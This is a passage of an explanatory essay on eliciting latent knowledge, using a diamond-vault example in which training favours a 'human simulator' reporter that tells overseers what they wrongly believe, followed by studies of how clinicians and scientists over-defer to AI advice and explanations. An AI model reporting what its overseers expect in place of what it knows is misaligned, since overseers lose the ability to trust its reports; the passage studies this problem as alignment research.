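| Nobody breaks in | The diamond is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | The diamond has gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts up the screen | The diamond is there | "No" | "Yes" |

If the developers train the reporter on 10,000 cases like those in the top two rows, both versions get all of them right, so the developers can't use the scores to pick the honest one. If another 20 cases like the one in the bottom row are included unnoticed, the developers mark "yes" as the correct answer because they have been fooled. The human simulator then scores 10,020 out of 10,020 and the direct translator scores 10,000, so training favours the wrong reporter.

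Better instruments help only up to a point. The developers could put a pressure sensor under the diamond, which would catch this thief, and add its readings to the training data. But a reporter could then learn to predict what people believe after seeing both the camera footage and the sensor readings, and another thief might fool those people by leaving a stone of the same weight.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Developers cannot directly reward a system for being right about facts that are latent for them. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method whose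 feedback depends only on a system's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

The main reason, as the table shows, is that two systems that behave identically throughout training receive identical feedback, so the feedback cannot select the honest one. The theorem does not imply that training will usually produce a human simulator, since an honest reporter might be simpler or easier for the training procedure to find. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine how a system arrives at its answers.

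The problem depends on both the AI's opacity and its epistemic authority. If people could read the AI's internal activity, they could see whether the reporter was using information about the diamond or a model of what people believe, and they could probably find the information about the diamond there themselves. If the AI had no better information about the vault than they did, they would lose nothing by ignoring the reporter. But people have neither the AI's information nor any view of how the reporter works, so they cannot tell which kind of reporter they have.

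The problem is still open, though researchers have some promising partial methods. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises evidence that models often contain knowledge that their outputs do not reliably express. Language models can estimate to some extent whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in their activations that correlate with whether a statement is true. The paper's method trains a model on answers that would satisfy judges of varying quality, with the kind of judge specified. Developers then ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal judge. This relies on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best judge in its training. It might instead produce what a slightly better-informed person would believe.

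Methods that translate activations into text face a similar difficulty. To find out whether a direction in the activations represents truth, researchers test it on statements they know to be true or false. On those statements, a direction that represents what well-informed people believe would give the same results. Researchers can separate the two possibilities by deceiving some of the judges about facts the researchers know. Success in such experiments would be good evidence, but the experiments can't include the facts that matter most, which no researcher knows.

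Even a perfect solution would only make the AI honest. People would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### How people defer in practice

Ideally, an explanation would lead people to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a study published in JAMA in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if the clinicians also saw a map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. The maps were meant to expose the bias, but with them accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the difference between those two drops could easily be chance.

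How much people trust an answer may not match what they do with it. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, doctors received advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice made the doctors less accurate regardless of where they thought it came from. Yifan Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Trust fell when people checked the citations.

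*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, the November 2026 paper on visible reasoning, draws on several of these studies but reports no new experiment. It argues that people come to defer to a model in two steps. First, phrases such as "I initially assume" or "upon reconsidering" make the model appear to reason. People then defer if they also believe that it reasons better than they do. In one study it describes, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Someone who thinks this way can mistake any error for superior insight.

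The paper also warns against inferring general competence from success at one task. Someone who has seen a program detect pneumonia well may expect it to recognise rarer diseases too. The paper recommends discouraging people from asking a model for its reasons at all, which seems too strong. The results on citations suggest that people adjust their trust when they check something and find it wrong, so it might be better to advise them to ask for reasons they can check, and then check them.

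Expertise may also help. The paper reports experiments on skin disease in which lay people followed AI advice too readily when it came with an explanation, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. But expertise doesn't protect people from wrong advice on questions that nobody in the field can answer.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision first, or wait before seeing the AI's, than when they were given simple explanations. People liked these designs least, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction may well choose one that encourages over-reliance.

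People can also defer without noticing, because they believe they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Other experiments have found that people think they understand a phenomenon better merely because they have read that scientists understand it.

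Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett apply such findings to research in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 article in Nature. They argue from earlier evidence and do not measure how scientists behave. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI, including an oracle that can digest more of the literature than any person. They worry that scientists who rely on such tools will overestimate how much they understand. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test. They may think the tools are neutral, when the tools reflect their makers' choices and data. Messeri and Crockett fear a period in which scientists produce more research but understand less.

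No one has shown that this is happening across science, and it would be hard to measure by counting papers or correct predictions, since both could rise even if it were. Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests a more direct test. A geophysicist who has worked with an aftershock network for a year could write down why aftershocks occur where they do, then predict, without the network, what would happen on a kind of fault she has not studied. If she does no better than she would have a year earlier, she has learned to use the network but has not learned much about earthquakes.
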